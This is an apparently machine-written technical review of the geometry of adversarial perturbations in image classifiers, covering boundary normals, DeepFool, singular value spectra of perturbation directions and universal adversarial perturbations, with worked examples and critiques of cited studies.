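# Low-dimensional subspaces of adversarial directions in neural networks, and what they say about the decision boundary

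## Decision boundaries, their normals and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns a label, such as "whale" or "turtle". Neural networks do this accurately on ordinary photographs, yet a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice can change the label. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. Adversarial perturbations are a security problem, but they can also be used to study the classifier. The shortest perturbation for a given photograph ends on the decision boundary between two labels and meets it at a right angle, so computing it for many photographs shows where the boundary lies and which way it faces at many points.

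In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) collected adversarial directions for images from ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They found these directions concentrated in a small part of the input space, far more than random directions would be. Later work has tried to explain this concentration and determine what it implies about the shape of the decision boundary. Nearly all of it concerns image classifiers, so the results may not hold for networks that process text or sound.

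### The boundary and its normal

An image with d values, one for each pixel and colour channel, is a point x in d-dimensional space. ImageNet networks usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, so d is 150,528. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, d is 3,072. The network computes a score for each of L classes, f_1(x) to f_L(x), and assigns the label of the class with the highest score. This divides the input space into regions, each with a single label.

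*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) and *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) both define the border between classes i and j as the set of inputs x where the two class scores are equal, f_i(x) = f_j(x). Taken literally, this definition is slightly too broad, because it includes points where i and j tie for third place, and crossing the surface there does not change the label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores are equal.

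The score gap F = f_i − f_j is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other. The boundary is where F(x) = 0, which is a single equation in the d coordinates of x, so we expect it to be a surface of d − 1 dimensions. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) state in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* that, for two-class networks whose units compute smooth functions, the boundary is such a surface with probability 1 after gradient descent from random initial weights. With more classes, the boundary is a union of such pieces, joined at their edges.

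A small step along the boundary leaves F at zero, so F has no slope in any direction along the boundary. The gradient ∇F(x), which lists the slope of F with respect to each pixel, must therefore point in the one remaining direction, perpendicular to the boundary. Dividing the gradient by its length gives the boundary normal, n = ∇F(x)/‖∇F(x)‖. Computing n takes one backward pass through the network, however large d is.

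Some boundary points have no normal. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, and its boundary consists of flat facets that meet at angles. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) calculates these angles from the orientations of neighbouring facets. The normal is constant on each facet but undefined at the creases between facets and at junctions where three classes meet. Fawzi and colleagues plotted flat cross-sections of several networks' boundaries and saw strong bending only at such junctions.

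### The minimal perturbation

The minimal perturbation r for an input x is the shortest vector, in Euclidean length, that changes the label when added to x. It is normal to the decision boundary where it meets it. If a ball centred on x grows until it first touches the boundary, r is the radius to the point of contact. The boundary cannot cut into the ball there, because the ball would have touched it sooner, so the two surfaces share a tangent plane. A ball's radius is perpendicular to the tangent plane at its endpoint, so r is perpendicular to the boundary.

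Lagrange multipliers give the same result. Minimising ‖r‖² subject to F(x + r) = 0 requires r = λ∇F(x + r) for some number λ. This gradient is taken at the boundary point, and the gradient at the photograph may point in a different direction if the boundary bends or the scores rise unevenly on the way to it. Creases are another exception. When one juts out towards x, the nearest boundary point can lie on the crease, and r then falls between the normals of the adjoining facets.

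Everything is explicit for a linear classifier. Let a two-class classifier have the score gap F(x) = w·x + b. Its gradient is w at every point, its boundary is a flat hyperplane, and every boundary normal is the same vector, w/‖w‖. The minimal perturbation is

r = −(F(x)/‖w‖²) w, with length |F(x)|/‖w‖.

For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary is the score gap divided by the length of the gradient. If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score gap w·x + b is 20, the gradient w has length 5, and the nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8), 4 units away.

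More classes complicate this in two ways. First, the nearest boundary need not be the one with the runner-up class. If a class trails by 2 points and the gradient of that gap has length 1, its boundary is 2 units away, while a class that trails by 3 points with a gradient of length 3 is only 1 unit away. The derivation in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the runner-up, so it gives the shortest route to that class only. Second, the boundaries of a linear classifier no longer share one normal. Their normals are the differences w_i − w_j between the classes' weight vectors, which span L − 1 dimensions (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*). A linear classifier for ImageNet would thus keep all its normals within 999 of the 150,528 input dimensions. Having few classes should therefore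 produce some concentration even without anything peculiar to deep networks. Deep networks typically need more than L dimensions, according to the same analysis.

### DeepFool

No formula gives the minimal perturbation for a deep network, so researchers usually approximate it with *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015). This algorithm treats the network as linear around the current point, uses the linear formula to step to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to push the result over the boundary. With two classes, this is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. On two ImageNet networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, the perturbations averaged 0.27% and 0.19% of the length of the image vector, at most a tenth as long as those from the fast gradient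 sign method, which takes a single step along the signs of the gradient.

The algorithm is greedy and, as its inventors noted, need not find the optimum. Each step follows the gradient at an intermediate point, so the sum of the steps may not align with the normal at the end point. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at its end point on CIFAR-10. The cosine would be 1 for a true minimal perturbation. It was 0.89 for LeNet, a small early network, but 0.14 for the deeper ResNet-18 and 0.21 for WRN-28-10, a wide relative of ResNet-18. A cosine of 0.14 is an angle of about 82 degrees, which makes the perturbation a poor estimate of the normal. It is still several times better than chance, since two random directions in 3,072 dimensions have a cosine of around 0.02.

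Their remedy alternates DeepFool with a projection. After DeepFool reaches the boundary, the algorithm computes the gradient there, keeps only the part of the perturbation along that gradient, and starts again from the shortened vector. The cosines rose to 0.72 and 0.80 on the two deeper networks. On ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, the median perturbation shrank from 0.31 to 0.09, so plain DeepFool had overestimated the distance to the boundary by more than a factor of three.

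This matters for any study that uses DeepFool's output as a stand-in for boundary normals, especially on deeper networks. A safeguard that takes little computation is to use the gradient of the score gap at the boundary point DeepFool reaches. This gradient is a true normal, though perhaps not at the boundary point nearest to the original image.

### How far a random direction has to go

Random noise has to be much larger than a perturbation along the normal n to change a label. Suppose a linear classifier's boundary is a distance D from x. A step of length t in a unit direction v moves t(n·v) closer to the boundary, so reaching it takes a step of length D/|n·v|, either forwards or backwards along v. If v is drawn uniformly at random, the squares of its d components add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. The same holds for the squared component along n, so |n·v| is about 1/√d and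 the required step is about √d times D. For an ImageNet-size image √d is nearly 390, and for CIFAR-10 about 55.

Fawzi and colleagues proved more generally that if an attacker may pick the best direction within a random m-dimensional subspace, the shortest successful step is about √(d/m) times the minimal one. When m is 1% of d, the factor is only 10. For a single direction, the theorem's constants are unavoidably loose because a random line can run almost parallel to the boundary. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) reports the same √d scaling for those two kinds of noise.

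For nonlinear networks, the theorem requires the boundary between two classes to be only slightly curved. Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction with 1,000 images on each of four network and dataset combinations, using random subspaces as small as a hundredth of the input dimension. The average ratio of measured to predicted length was between 1.00 and 1.10. On ImageNet, the smallest subspaces still had about 1,500 dimensions, so the agreement is more direct evidence for the scaling in subspaces of that size than for single directions.

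Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put the random step for most ImageNet photographs at about 20,000, compared with an average photograph length of 50,000. Random vectors of length 2,000 changed the label of only 10% of photographs, but a universal perturbation of the same length, which is a single fixed vector added to every image, changed most labels.

On average, a random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space contains a fraction m/d of any vector's squared length. For 100 dimensions of an ImageNet-size input, that is 0.07%. If a 100-dimensional subspace contained even a tenth of the squared length of the boundary normals, that would be far more than expected by chance.

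### Singular value decomposition

Researchers find such a subspace using singular value decomposition. They place a set of vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix A. The decomposition first finds the direction along which the vectors' components have the largest sum of squares, and the square root of that sum is the first singular value. It then chooses each further direction in the same way from those perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until none is left. In symbols, A = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U are the directions, the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values from largest to smallest, and V describes how the original vectors combine the directions. The rank of A is the number of nonzero singular values.

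Two extreme cases help in interpreting the singular values. For 100 vectors of length 1, the squares of the singular values add up to 100. If the vectors are all parallel, the first singular value is 10 and the rest are zero. If they are all perpendicular to one another, all 100 singular values equal 1. The boundary normals of a two-class linear classifier are all parallel, so their matrix has rank 1. Perturbations from opposite sides of the boundary point in opposite directions, but reversing a column doesn't change the singular values.

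The exact rank is of little use with real networks, because the slightest variation among the vectors makes every singular value nonzero. The rate at which the singular value spectrum (the full list of singular values in decreasing order) falls, compared with that of random vectors, is more informative.

### Three quantities called "low-dimensional"

The literature applies the phrase "low-dimensional", or "low-rank", to three different things.

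This section is mainly about the shared normal subspace. To measure its dimension, we stack boundary normals from many inputs, one per input, in a matrix and find how few directions account for most of their length. If that number is small, the boundary has similar orientations near very different photographs.

A per-input adversarial subspace describes a single input. Its dimension is the number of mutually perpendicular directions that reach the boundary from that input within a chosen length. Paiton and colleagues followed up to 50 such directions per image on CIFAR-10. This number can be large even when the boundary is flat. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) shows that up to 1/α² perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of α with a single gradient, as long as the input space has that many dimensions. For the two-class linear classifier, allowing steps ten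 times the minimal length gives α = 0.1, so 100 perpendicular directions reach the boundary even though all the classifier's normals lie on one line.

Matrix rank is a different measure, computed from the singular values of a single perturbation, with each colour channel treated as a matrix. Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco (2024), in *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack*, found that perturbations from projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated gradient steps under a size limit, mostly alter only some of an image's singular values. They also built an attack that caps the rank. At a fifth of the maximum rank, it cut the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet to 1%, against 0.3% for the uncapped attack of equal length. Low rank in this sense is a kind of visual simplicity, and is unrelated to whether perturbations for different images resemble one another. For example, a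 change to one colour channel of a single pixel has rank 1, but a 224 × 224 image allows 150,528 such changes, all perpendicular to one another. Conversely, a linear classifier's boundary has only one normal direction, which can look like static and have full rank as an image.

Liu and colleagues mix these meanings when they claim that adversarial perturbations are "inherently low-rank". Their experiment measures matrix rank, using the singular values of each channel. Their proof observes that the minimal perturbation of a linearised network is a combination of the gradients of the class scores at that input, and so lies in a space with at most as many dimensions as there are classes. This is correct, but the gradients change from one image to the next. With 1,000 classes, the limit is 1,000 dimensions at each input, but the normals at enough different inputs can still span the whole input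 space.

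## Measuring how boundary normals concentrate across inputs

On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation of length 2,000 changed the label of 85% of validation photographs, far more than a random vector of the same length. If the boundary's normals near different photographs pointed in unrelated directions, no single vector could align with many of them at once, and even the best universal perturbation would need a length comparable to the roughly 20,000 that a random vector needs. Because a vector ten times shorter was enough, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for correlations among the normals.

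### The matrix N

They took n photographs from the ImageNet validation set and approximated the minimal perturbation r(x_i) for each. They then divided each perturbation by its length. Without this step, a photograph far from the boundary would count for more than one close to it, although only the orientation is of interest. The resulting unit vectors are the columns of a matrix with d rows and n columns:

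N = [ r(x_1)/‖r(x_1)‖, …, r(x_n)/‖r(x_n)‖ ].

Finally, they plotted the singular values of N for CaffeNet beside those of a matrix whose columns were random unit vectors. The singular values of N fell quickly, while those of the random matrix fell slowly because random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another. They inferred that a subspace S with far fewer than d dimensions "contains most normal vectors to the decision boundary" near natural images.

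To test this, they drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and added it to photographs not used in the decomposition. It changed the label of nearly 38% of them, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole input space. Because the photographs were new, the subspace can't merely fit the normals used to build it.

The 38% is weaker evidence for the word "most" than it looks. A random vector of length 2,000 in a 100-dimensional space has a component of about 2,000/√100 = 200 along any given direction in that space, compared with about 5 for a random vector of the same length in the whole input space. A random step of 20,000 implies a typical distance to the boundary of about 50. So if a normal had just a quarter of its length inside S, which is 6% of its squared length, a random vector of length 2,000 from S would typically move the photograph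 50 units along the normal, enough to reach a flat boundary. Even if S contained the normals completely, that would not guarantee 100%, since about half of all random vectors point away from the nearest boundary. The test shows that S is aligned with the normals far better than chance, but it does not measure how much of their length lies in S.

The baseline was also easy to beat, because random noise spreads evenly over all the input dimensions. A subspace spanned by 100 smooth image patterns, chosen without looking at the network, might also have done better than 10%, but the experiment did not include this control.

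### Explained energy and the participation ratio

A direct measure of how much the subspace holds is the explained energy. Writing σ_i for the singular values, the explained energy of the first k directions is

E_k = (σ_1² + … + σ_k²) / (σ_1² + … + σ_n²).

Each column of N has length 1, so the denominator is n. E_k is therefore the squared length of a normal's projection onto the first k directions, averaged over the inputs.

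Suppose four normals in three dimensions are (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0). Their squared components add up to 1 + 1 + 0.64 + 0.64 = 3.28 along the first axis, 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 along the second, and 0 along the third. The cross terms between the first two axes, 0.48 and −0.48, cancel, so the axes are the singular directions. The squared singular values are 3.28, 0.72 and 0, and the first direction holds 3.28/4 = 82% of the energy.

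Subtracting the average normal first, as ordinary principal component analysis does, would be a mistake. The average here is (0.9, 0, 0), and subtracting it leaves only 0.04 of the 3.28 along the first axis. The second axis would then come out as the main direction, even though all four normals point mostly along the first.

The participation ratio turns a whole spectrum into a single effective number of dimensions:

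PR = (σ_1² + … + σ_n²)² / (σ_1⁴ + … + σ_n⁴).

It equals 1 when all the normals are parallel, and k when k directions share the energy equally. In the example it is 16/(3.28² + 0.72²), or about 1.42. For unit vectors, it is the reciprocal of the average squared cosine over all pairs of normals, including each normal paired with itself, so it can be computed without a singular value decomposition.

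Two other summaries are common. One is the smallest number of directions that holds a chosen share of the energy, such as 95%. The other is the intrinsic dimension, which divides the total energy by the largest squared singular value. These measures can disagree badly when a spectrum has a long tail. Suppose one direction holds half the energy, and 1,000 further directions share the other half equally:

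| Measure | The four normals above | One strong direction and a long tail |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 1.22 | 2 |
| Participation ratio | 1.42 | 4.0 |
| Directions needed for 95% of the energy | 2 | 901 |

The long-tailed set is thus 2-dimensional or 901-dimensional, depending on the measure. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plotted the decay for CaffeNet without choosing a measure or a cut-off. They chose to use 100 directions in their test, but they do not identify 100 as the dimension of S.

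Explained energy is an average, so a subspace could score well and still miss some inputs altogether. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, limit how many it can miss. Let p be the share of inputs whose unit gradient has a projection of length at least α onto the first k directions. Each of these inputs adds at most 1 to the average squared length, and each of the others adds less than α². So E_k is at most p + (1 − p)α², which rearranges to

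p ≥ (E_k − α²)/(1 − α²).

With E_k = 82% and α = 0.5, at least 76% of inputs have half or more of their gradient's length in the subspace. With E_k = 30%, the guarantee drops to 7%. The theorem applies to two-class networks and uses gradients at the inputs instead of normals at the boundary.

### Gradients at the inputs

A gradient at the input takes one backward pass, whereas a minimal perturbation takes a search. Engineers who study how uncertain inputs affect a simulation had already developed a method for finding common directions among gradients, called active subspaces. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Subspace of Neural Networks*, applied it to image classifiers. The method averages the outer product of the gradient with itself over the data:

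C = E[∇c(x) ∇c(x)ᵀ],

where c is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues span the active subspace. If the gradients were unit normals taken at the boundary, C would be NNᵀ/n, and its eigenvalues would be σ_i²/n.

Loss gradients differ from unit normals in both length and location. For a two-class network with cross-entropy loss, ∇c = −(1 − p)∇F, where F is the score gap in favour of the correct class and p is the probability the network gives that class. The loss gradient points opposite to ∇F and shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct class. If ∇F is the same for both, an image with p = 0.5 contributes 2,500 times as much to C as one with p = 0.99. With more classes, the loss gradient is a weighted sum of the score-gap gradients against each other class. The spectrum of C therefore mostly reflects uncertain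 and misclassified images.

In return, C supports conclusions about the function as a whole. If all but r of its eigenvalues are zero, the loss does not change along the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are zero. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the same kind of matrix, computed for the network's output, the average gradient outer product, and links it to functions that vary only within a low-dimensional subspace. If the eigenvalues outside the top r are small but not zero, a function of the r active coordinates alone can approximate the loss, with mean squared error at most a constant times the sum of those small eigenvalues. We can't draw these conclusions from N, because it discards the size of the gradients and samples only points on the boundary.

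Cui and colleagues measured the spectrum mainly at hidden layers, using gradients with respect to a layer's activations instead of the pixels. In a 19-layer network (VGG-19) trained on CIFAR-10, the singular values at layers 4 to 7 fell almost exponentially. These layers have between 8,192 and 16,384 neurons, but only 105, 84, 54 and 36 active directions respectively. The stated tolerance was 5% of the energy, but their estimation formula compares square roots of energies, which makes the tolerance nearly 10%. Their other figures support this. At layer 5, the first 75 directions leave out 11% of the energy, so 84 directions could hardly leave out only 5%.

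The spectrum of ResNet-110 fell less sharply. Cui and colleagues suggest this may be because each residual block adds its output to its input, so the block's matrix of derivatives includes an identity matrix, which has full rank. If they are right, results from older networks without residual connections may overstate the concentration in newer ones.

Choi and Farnia (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Directions*, computed loss gradients with respect to the pixels for several convolutional networks, including ResNets, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-V2-S. They plotted the singular values for each network and dataset they tried, and always found a unique top singular value. Their game-theoretic argument requires this uniqueness, but it is weak evidence of concentration because almost any finite set of vectors, even a random one, has a unique top singular value.

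Their fooling rates are more informative. On ImageNet, a vector of fixed length along the top direction changed between 87% and 94% of labels on six networks. But these vectors were a tenth as long as the average image, while the length of 2,000 used in the CaffeNet test was only 4% of the average.

### Singular vectors of hidden-layer Jacobians

In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) looked for directions that disturb a hidden layer, without referring to the decision boundary. Let f_i(x) be the output of layer i. Its Jacobian J_i(x) is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each pixel, so a small perturbation v changes the layer's output by about J_i(x)v. They stacked the Jacobians of 64 images into one matrix and searched for the v whose product with that matrix is largest.

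The chain rule links this directly to boundary normals. The gradient of the score gap with respect to the pixels is J_i(x)ᵀg, where g is the gap's gradient with respect to the layer's output. The pixel gradient will have a large component along a direction that the Jacobian amplifies, unless g is small for the corresponding features. In a two-class network, if the "layer" is the score gap itself, the Jacobian is a single row, ∇Fᵀ. The stack is then a matrix of unnormalised gradients, and its ordinary top singular vector is an active-subspace direction.

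Khrulkov and Oseledets used a variant of singular vectors. They limited the largest change to any pixel and measured the change in the layer by its 10-norm, the tenth root of the sum of tenth powers, which gives most weight to the largest changes. For the first pooling layer of VGG-19, the full matrix would have taken about 30 terabytes to store, so they used automatic differentiation to compute only its products with vectors. They repeated these products until the direction stopped changing.

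On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with each pixel changed by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale, the best vectors changed 60% of predicted labels on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50. For one layer of VGG-19, a vector computed from only 16 photographs changed 56% of labels, which suggests that the Jacobians share strong directions across images.

The singular value was a poor predictor of the effect on labels. On VGG-16, a layer with a singular value of 1,166 gave the 52% vector, while one with a singular value of 6,283 gave 50%. Amplifying a disturbance in a hidden layer does not necessarily move the input towards the boundary, since later layers may not pass the disturbance on. The method also returns one vector at a time, so there is no spectrum from which to calculate explained energy. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024)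 later adapted the method to produce perturbations that alter only some of the pixels.

Researchers can also compare perturbations by how they change a network's hidden features. *Subspace Defense* (2024) subtracts the hidden features of adversarial images from those of the originals, and finds that the singular values of the differences decay faster than those of the adversarial features. This concentration in feature space does not imply that the pixel perturbations are also concentrated, because the Jacobian that maps pixel changes to feature changes varies between images, and quite different pixel changes can therefore produce the same feature change.

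### Attack directions from a few images

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, stayed closest to the original design. They scaled perturbations to unit length, stacked them as the rows of a matrix and took its top singular vector. They did this separately for three attacks: the loss gradient, its signs (the fast gradient sign method) and DeepFool. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the singular values dropped in a similar way for all three attacks, whether computed from 500 or 10,000 test images.

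The agreement is encouraging, but the vectors in each of the three sets may not be boundary normals. The loss gradient is computed at the input, where its direction may differ from that at the boundary. Taking signs gives every pixel the same weight, which changes the direction. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations point far from the true normals on the same kind of network and dataset, so the DeepFool spectrum may reflect the algorithm's path as much as the boundary. The problem may be smaller for CaffeNet because it is much shallower, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues treated its perturbations as normals without reporting how close they were to the true ones.

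On ImageNet, Kamath and colleagues estimated the top direction from 64 images and tested it on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. A vector with 4% of the average image length changed 9% to 13% of labels, and one with 14% of that length changed 24% to 38%. Universal perturbations from the original algorithm, limited to the same 64 images, did about as well, changing 9% to 11% of labels at the shorter length and 28% to 36% at the longer. Random noise of the shorter relative length changed 10% of labels on CaffeNet, which is close to the rates for both methods at that length. Kamath and colleagues listed no rates for random noise on the three networks they tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the shared direction.

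Using 128 or 1,024 images instead of 64 did not improve the fooling rates. Kamath and colleagues support this with a theorem that a good estimate needs on the order of r log d/ε² images, where r is the intrinsic dimension and ε sets the permitted error. The theorem also requires the gap between the top two squared singular values to be larger than ε times the top one.

For an ImageNet-size input, log d is about 12. If we leave out the theorem's unspecified constant and set ε = 0.5, an estimate needs about 58 images when one direction holds 82% of the energy, but nearly 4,800 when it holds 1%. By this theorem, a sample of 64 is therefore safe only when a single direction dominates. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is weaker than their experimental results.

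### One class at a time

Pooling all classes in one matrix can hide differences between them, because singular values don't change when a column's sign flips. Two classes that need perturbations in opposite directions therefore look the same. Building the matrix from a single class avoids this ambiguity. Dohmatob and colleagues do this by averaging only over inputs on one side of the boundary.

Experiments with single classes suggest that gradients agree more within a class than across classes. Cui and colleagues built universal perturbations by repeatedly stepping along the leading active-subspace direction and recomputing it. With vectors of length 10, they compared attacks on one class with attacks on the whole dataset, measuring success on test images:

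| Dataset | One class | All classes | Random vector, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing, 10 classes) | 98.0% | 73.3% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 74.9% | 17.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 92.1% | 83.5% | 52.0% |

They tried only one class per dataset, and classes can differ greatly. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) derived one perturbation per class directly from a network's weights, ignoring its nonlinear units. These perturbations changed VGG-16's predictions for 46% of ImageNet images on average. The rate was below 20% for 77 of the 1,000 classes and above 80% for 37.

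Gupta and colleagues also calculated a spectrum, but for all classes together. They stacked fast-gradient-sign perturbations for test images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found that the singular values decayed quickly. Random vectors from the span of the first five singular vectors changed 36% of labels on average, on a separate part of the test set. For an adversarially trained network, the decay was slower and the rate was 1.7%. The lower rate may be due to less concentrated normals, but adversarial training also moves the boundary further away, so vectors of a fixed size would change fewer labels even if the normals were just as concentrated.

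Five directions are few compared with MNIST's 784 pixels, but with only ten classes, even a linear classifier's normals would span at most nine dimensions. ImageNet is a harder test because it has 1,000 classes. None of these studies reports a full spectrum for each class of an ImageNet network, which would show whether the shared subspace is common to all classes or a collection of smaller subspaces.

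### What the sample can and cannot show

N has n columns, so its rank is at most n. With 100 photographs, 100 directions hold all the energy even if the normals are random. With 1,000 random unit vectors in an ImageNet-size space, the best 100 directions hold about 11%, and with 50,000 they hold about 0.5%. Explained energy is therefore hard to interpret without n, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not give for their CaffeNet spectrum. Their random baseline partly makes up for this, since a matrix of the same size with random columns has the same limit on its rank.

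The limit matters less once there are more images than input dimensions. Kamath and colleagues used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, more than the 3,072 input dimensions, and the singular values still dropped. ImageNet has only 50,000 validation photographs for 150,528 dimensions, so a better safeguard there is to find the directions on one set of photographs and calculate the explained energy on another. For random normals, 100 directions would then explain 0.07% of the energy, regardless of n. The 38% test also used new photographs, but it measured a fooling rate instead of the explained energy.

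The result also depends on which inputs are sampled. In the four-normal example, sampling only the first two normals puts all the energy in one direction, while sampling only the last two puts 64% in that direction. For a real network, the mix of classes and the kind of photographs similarly affect the result. Each photograph contributes only the normal at its nearest boundary point, so the spectrum describes the boundary near natural images, and most of the boundary may lie elsewhere.

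### Few measurements on recent networks

Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another, have replaced convolutional networks in many uses, but there appears to be no published spectrum of N for a vision transformer. The most recent network covered above is EfficientNet-V2-S, from 2021, and Choi and Farnia measured its loss gradients rather than its boundary normals.

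For minimal perturbations on ImageNet, the main direct evidence is still the spectrum of CaffeNet. Recent papers on related subjects do not test whether perturbations for different images share directions. Liu and colleagues included a vision transformer, but measured how much the singular values within each image changed, averaged over 1,000 images. Paiton and colleagues used 100 test images and two ResNet architectures. Their directions could be pooled across images to form a shared spectrum, but their results concern distances and curvature within each image's own subspace. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) mentions the shared normal subspace in its review of earlier work, as something that universal perturbations "suggest".

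## How a shared subspace lets one perturbation fool most inputs

Adding a vector v to a photograph moves it across a flat decision boundary at distance D once v·n, the component of v along the boundary's unit normal n, reaches D. A universal perturbation is a single v that must meet this condition for most photographs, each with its own n and D.

Suppose every photograph is at distance D = 1 from its boundary, and the normals take only 100 directions, all perpendicular to one another. Adding those 100 unit normals gives a perturbation that moves every photograph 1 unit along its own normal, which is enough to reach its boundary. By Pythagoras's theorem, this perturbation is only √100 = 10 units long. If the normals took 150,000 perpendicular directions, it would be about 387 units long. The length depends on how many dimensions the normals span, however many photographs there are.

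### Building a universal perturbation

The original algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues builds such a sum from a set of training photographs, 10,000 in the main ImageNet experiment. It starts with v = 0 and goes through the photographs in turn. For each photograph x whose label v does not already change, it runs DeepFool from x + v to find the shortest addition that would change the label, and adds this to v. When v exceeds the size limit, the algorithm projects it back to the nearest allowed vector. Under a Euclidean limit, this shortens v. Under a max-norm limit, which caps the change to any single pixel value, it clips each value separately. Projection can undo the effect on earlier photographs, so the algorithm makes several passes, until v changes a target share of labels.

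Because DeepFool starts from x + v, each step adds only the extra change v needs to fool the network on x. Summing the separate adversarial perturbations of all the photographs worked much less well on CaffeNet at the same length, possibly because perturbations in opposite directions cancel and the sum goes much further along common directions than necessary.

With each pixel value changed by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale, the perturbations changed between 77.8% (VGG-19) and 93.7% (VGG-F, a small early network) of predicted labels on ImageNet validation photographs. Each perturbation was tested on the same network used to compute it. With a Euclidean limit of 2,000 instead, the rates ranged from 82.0% to 90.3%. The first limit allows a Euclidean length of up to 3,880, reached when all 150,528 values change by 10. On GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from 500 training photographs, half as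 many as there are classes, changed more than 30% of validation labels.

Newer methods do better under the same max-norm limit. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents one that makes the network harder to fool while computing the perturbation. Before each update, the method slightly adjusts the network's weights and then the photographs to increase the network's confidence in its original labels. Across five networks, the perturbation changed 95.9% of labels on average.

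Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, use no photographs at all. They add the current perturbation to random noise, crop and enlarge parts of the result, and treat these crops as images to attack. Each update increases the activations in the network's convolutional layers. Their average was 89.95% on the same five networks. The table lists the four of these networks that the original experiments also covered:

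| Network | Original algorithm | Original algorithm, re-run in 2025 | Adjusted weights and photographs (2025) | No photographs (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 55.0% | 93.3% | 81.4% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 75.4% | 98.4% | 96.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 74.8% | 97.8% | 94.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 57.4% | 92.9% | 85.7% |

Zhang and colleagues re-ran the original algorithm and got low figures for GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, which suggests that it is sensitive to details of the implementation. With only 500 photographs, the original algorithm changed 16% to 49% of labels across their five networks, while their own method changed 84% to 97%. Lee and colleagues succeeded without photographs, so the weights alone seem to largely determine which directions work. All the same-network rates here are for convolutional networks designed in 2015 or earlier, so they show progress in attacks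 more than the state of current classifiers.

### The flat-boundary theorem

In their 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved a general version of the argument about perpendicular normals. To simplify the statement, they set every input's distance to the boundary to 1. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- There is an m-dimensional subspace S such that, for almost every input, the projection of the boundary normal onto S has length at least 1 − ξ.
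- The boundary is locally flat, in the sense that if v is no longer than ρ and its component along an input's normal is at least 1 in either direction, then x + v or x − v has a different label from x.

Here ρ = √(em)/(δ(1 − ξ)), where e ≈ 2.718 and δ is the fraction of inputs on which the attack may fail. By the theorem, there is a vector v of length at most ρ such that, for at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs x, x + v or x − v has a different label from x.

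The proof draws v at random from the vectors of length ρ in S. The size of its component along any one normal is typically about ρ(1 − ξ)/√m, and the formula for ρ makes ρ large enough that this size is below 1 with probability at most δ. For each input, v or −v therefore fools the network with probability at least 1 − δ. The expected share of inputs for which one of the two succeeds is then also at least 1 − δ, so at least one choice of v achieves that share. Since the average share missed is at most δ, no more than half of the draws can miss a share greater than 2δ.

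The required length therefore scales with √m, whereas for a random vector from the whole input space it scales with √d. With m = 100 and d = 150,000, √m is 10 and √d is 387, so confining the normals to the subspace makes the required vector about 39 times shorter. For δ = 0.2 and ξ = 0, the full formula gives a required length of 82 times the distance to the boundary with the subspace and about 3,200 times that distance without it. At a typical ImageNet distance of 50, the required lengths are 4,100 with the subspace and 160,000 without it. The latter is three times the length of an average photograph's pixel vector.

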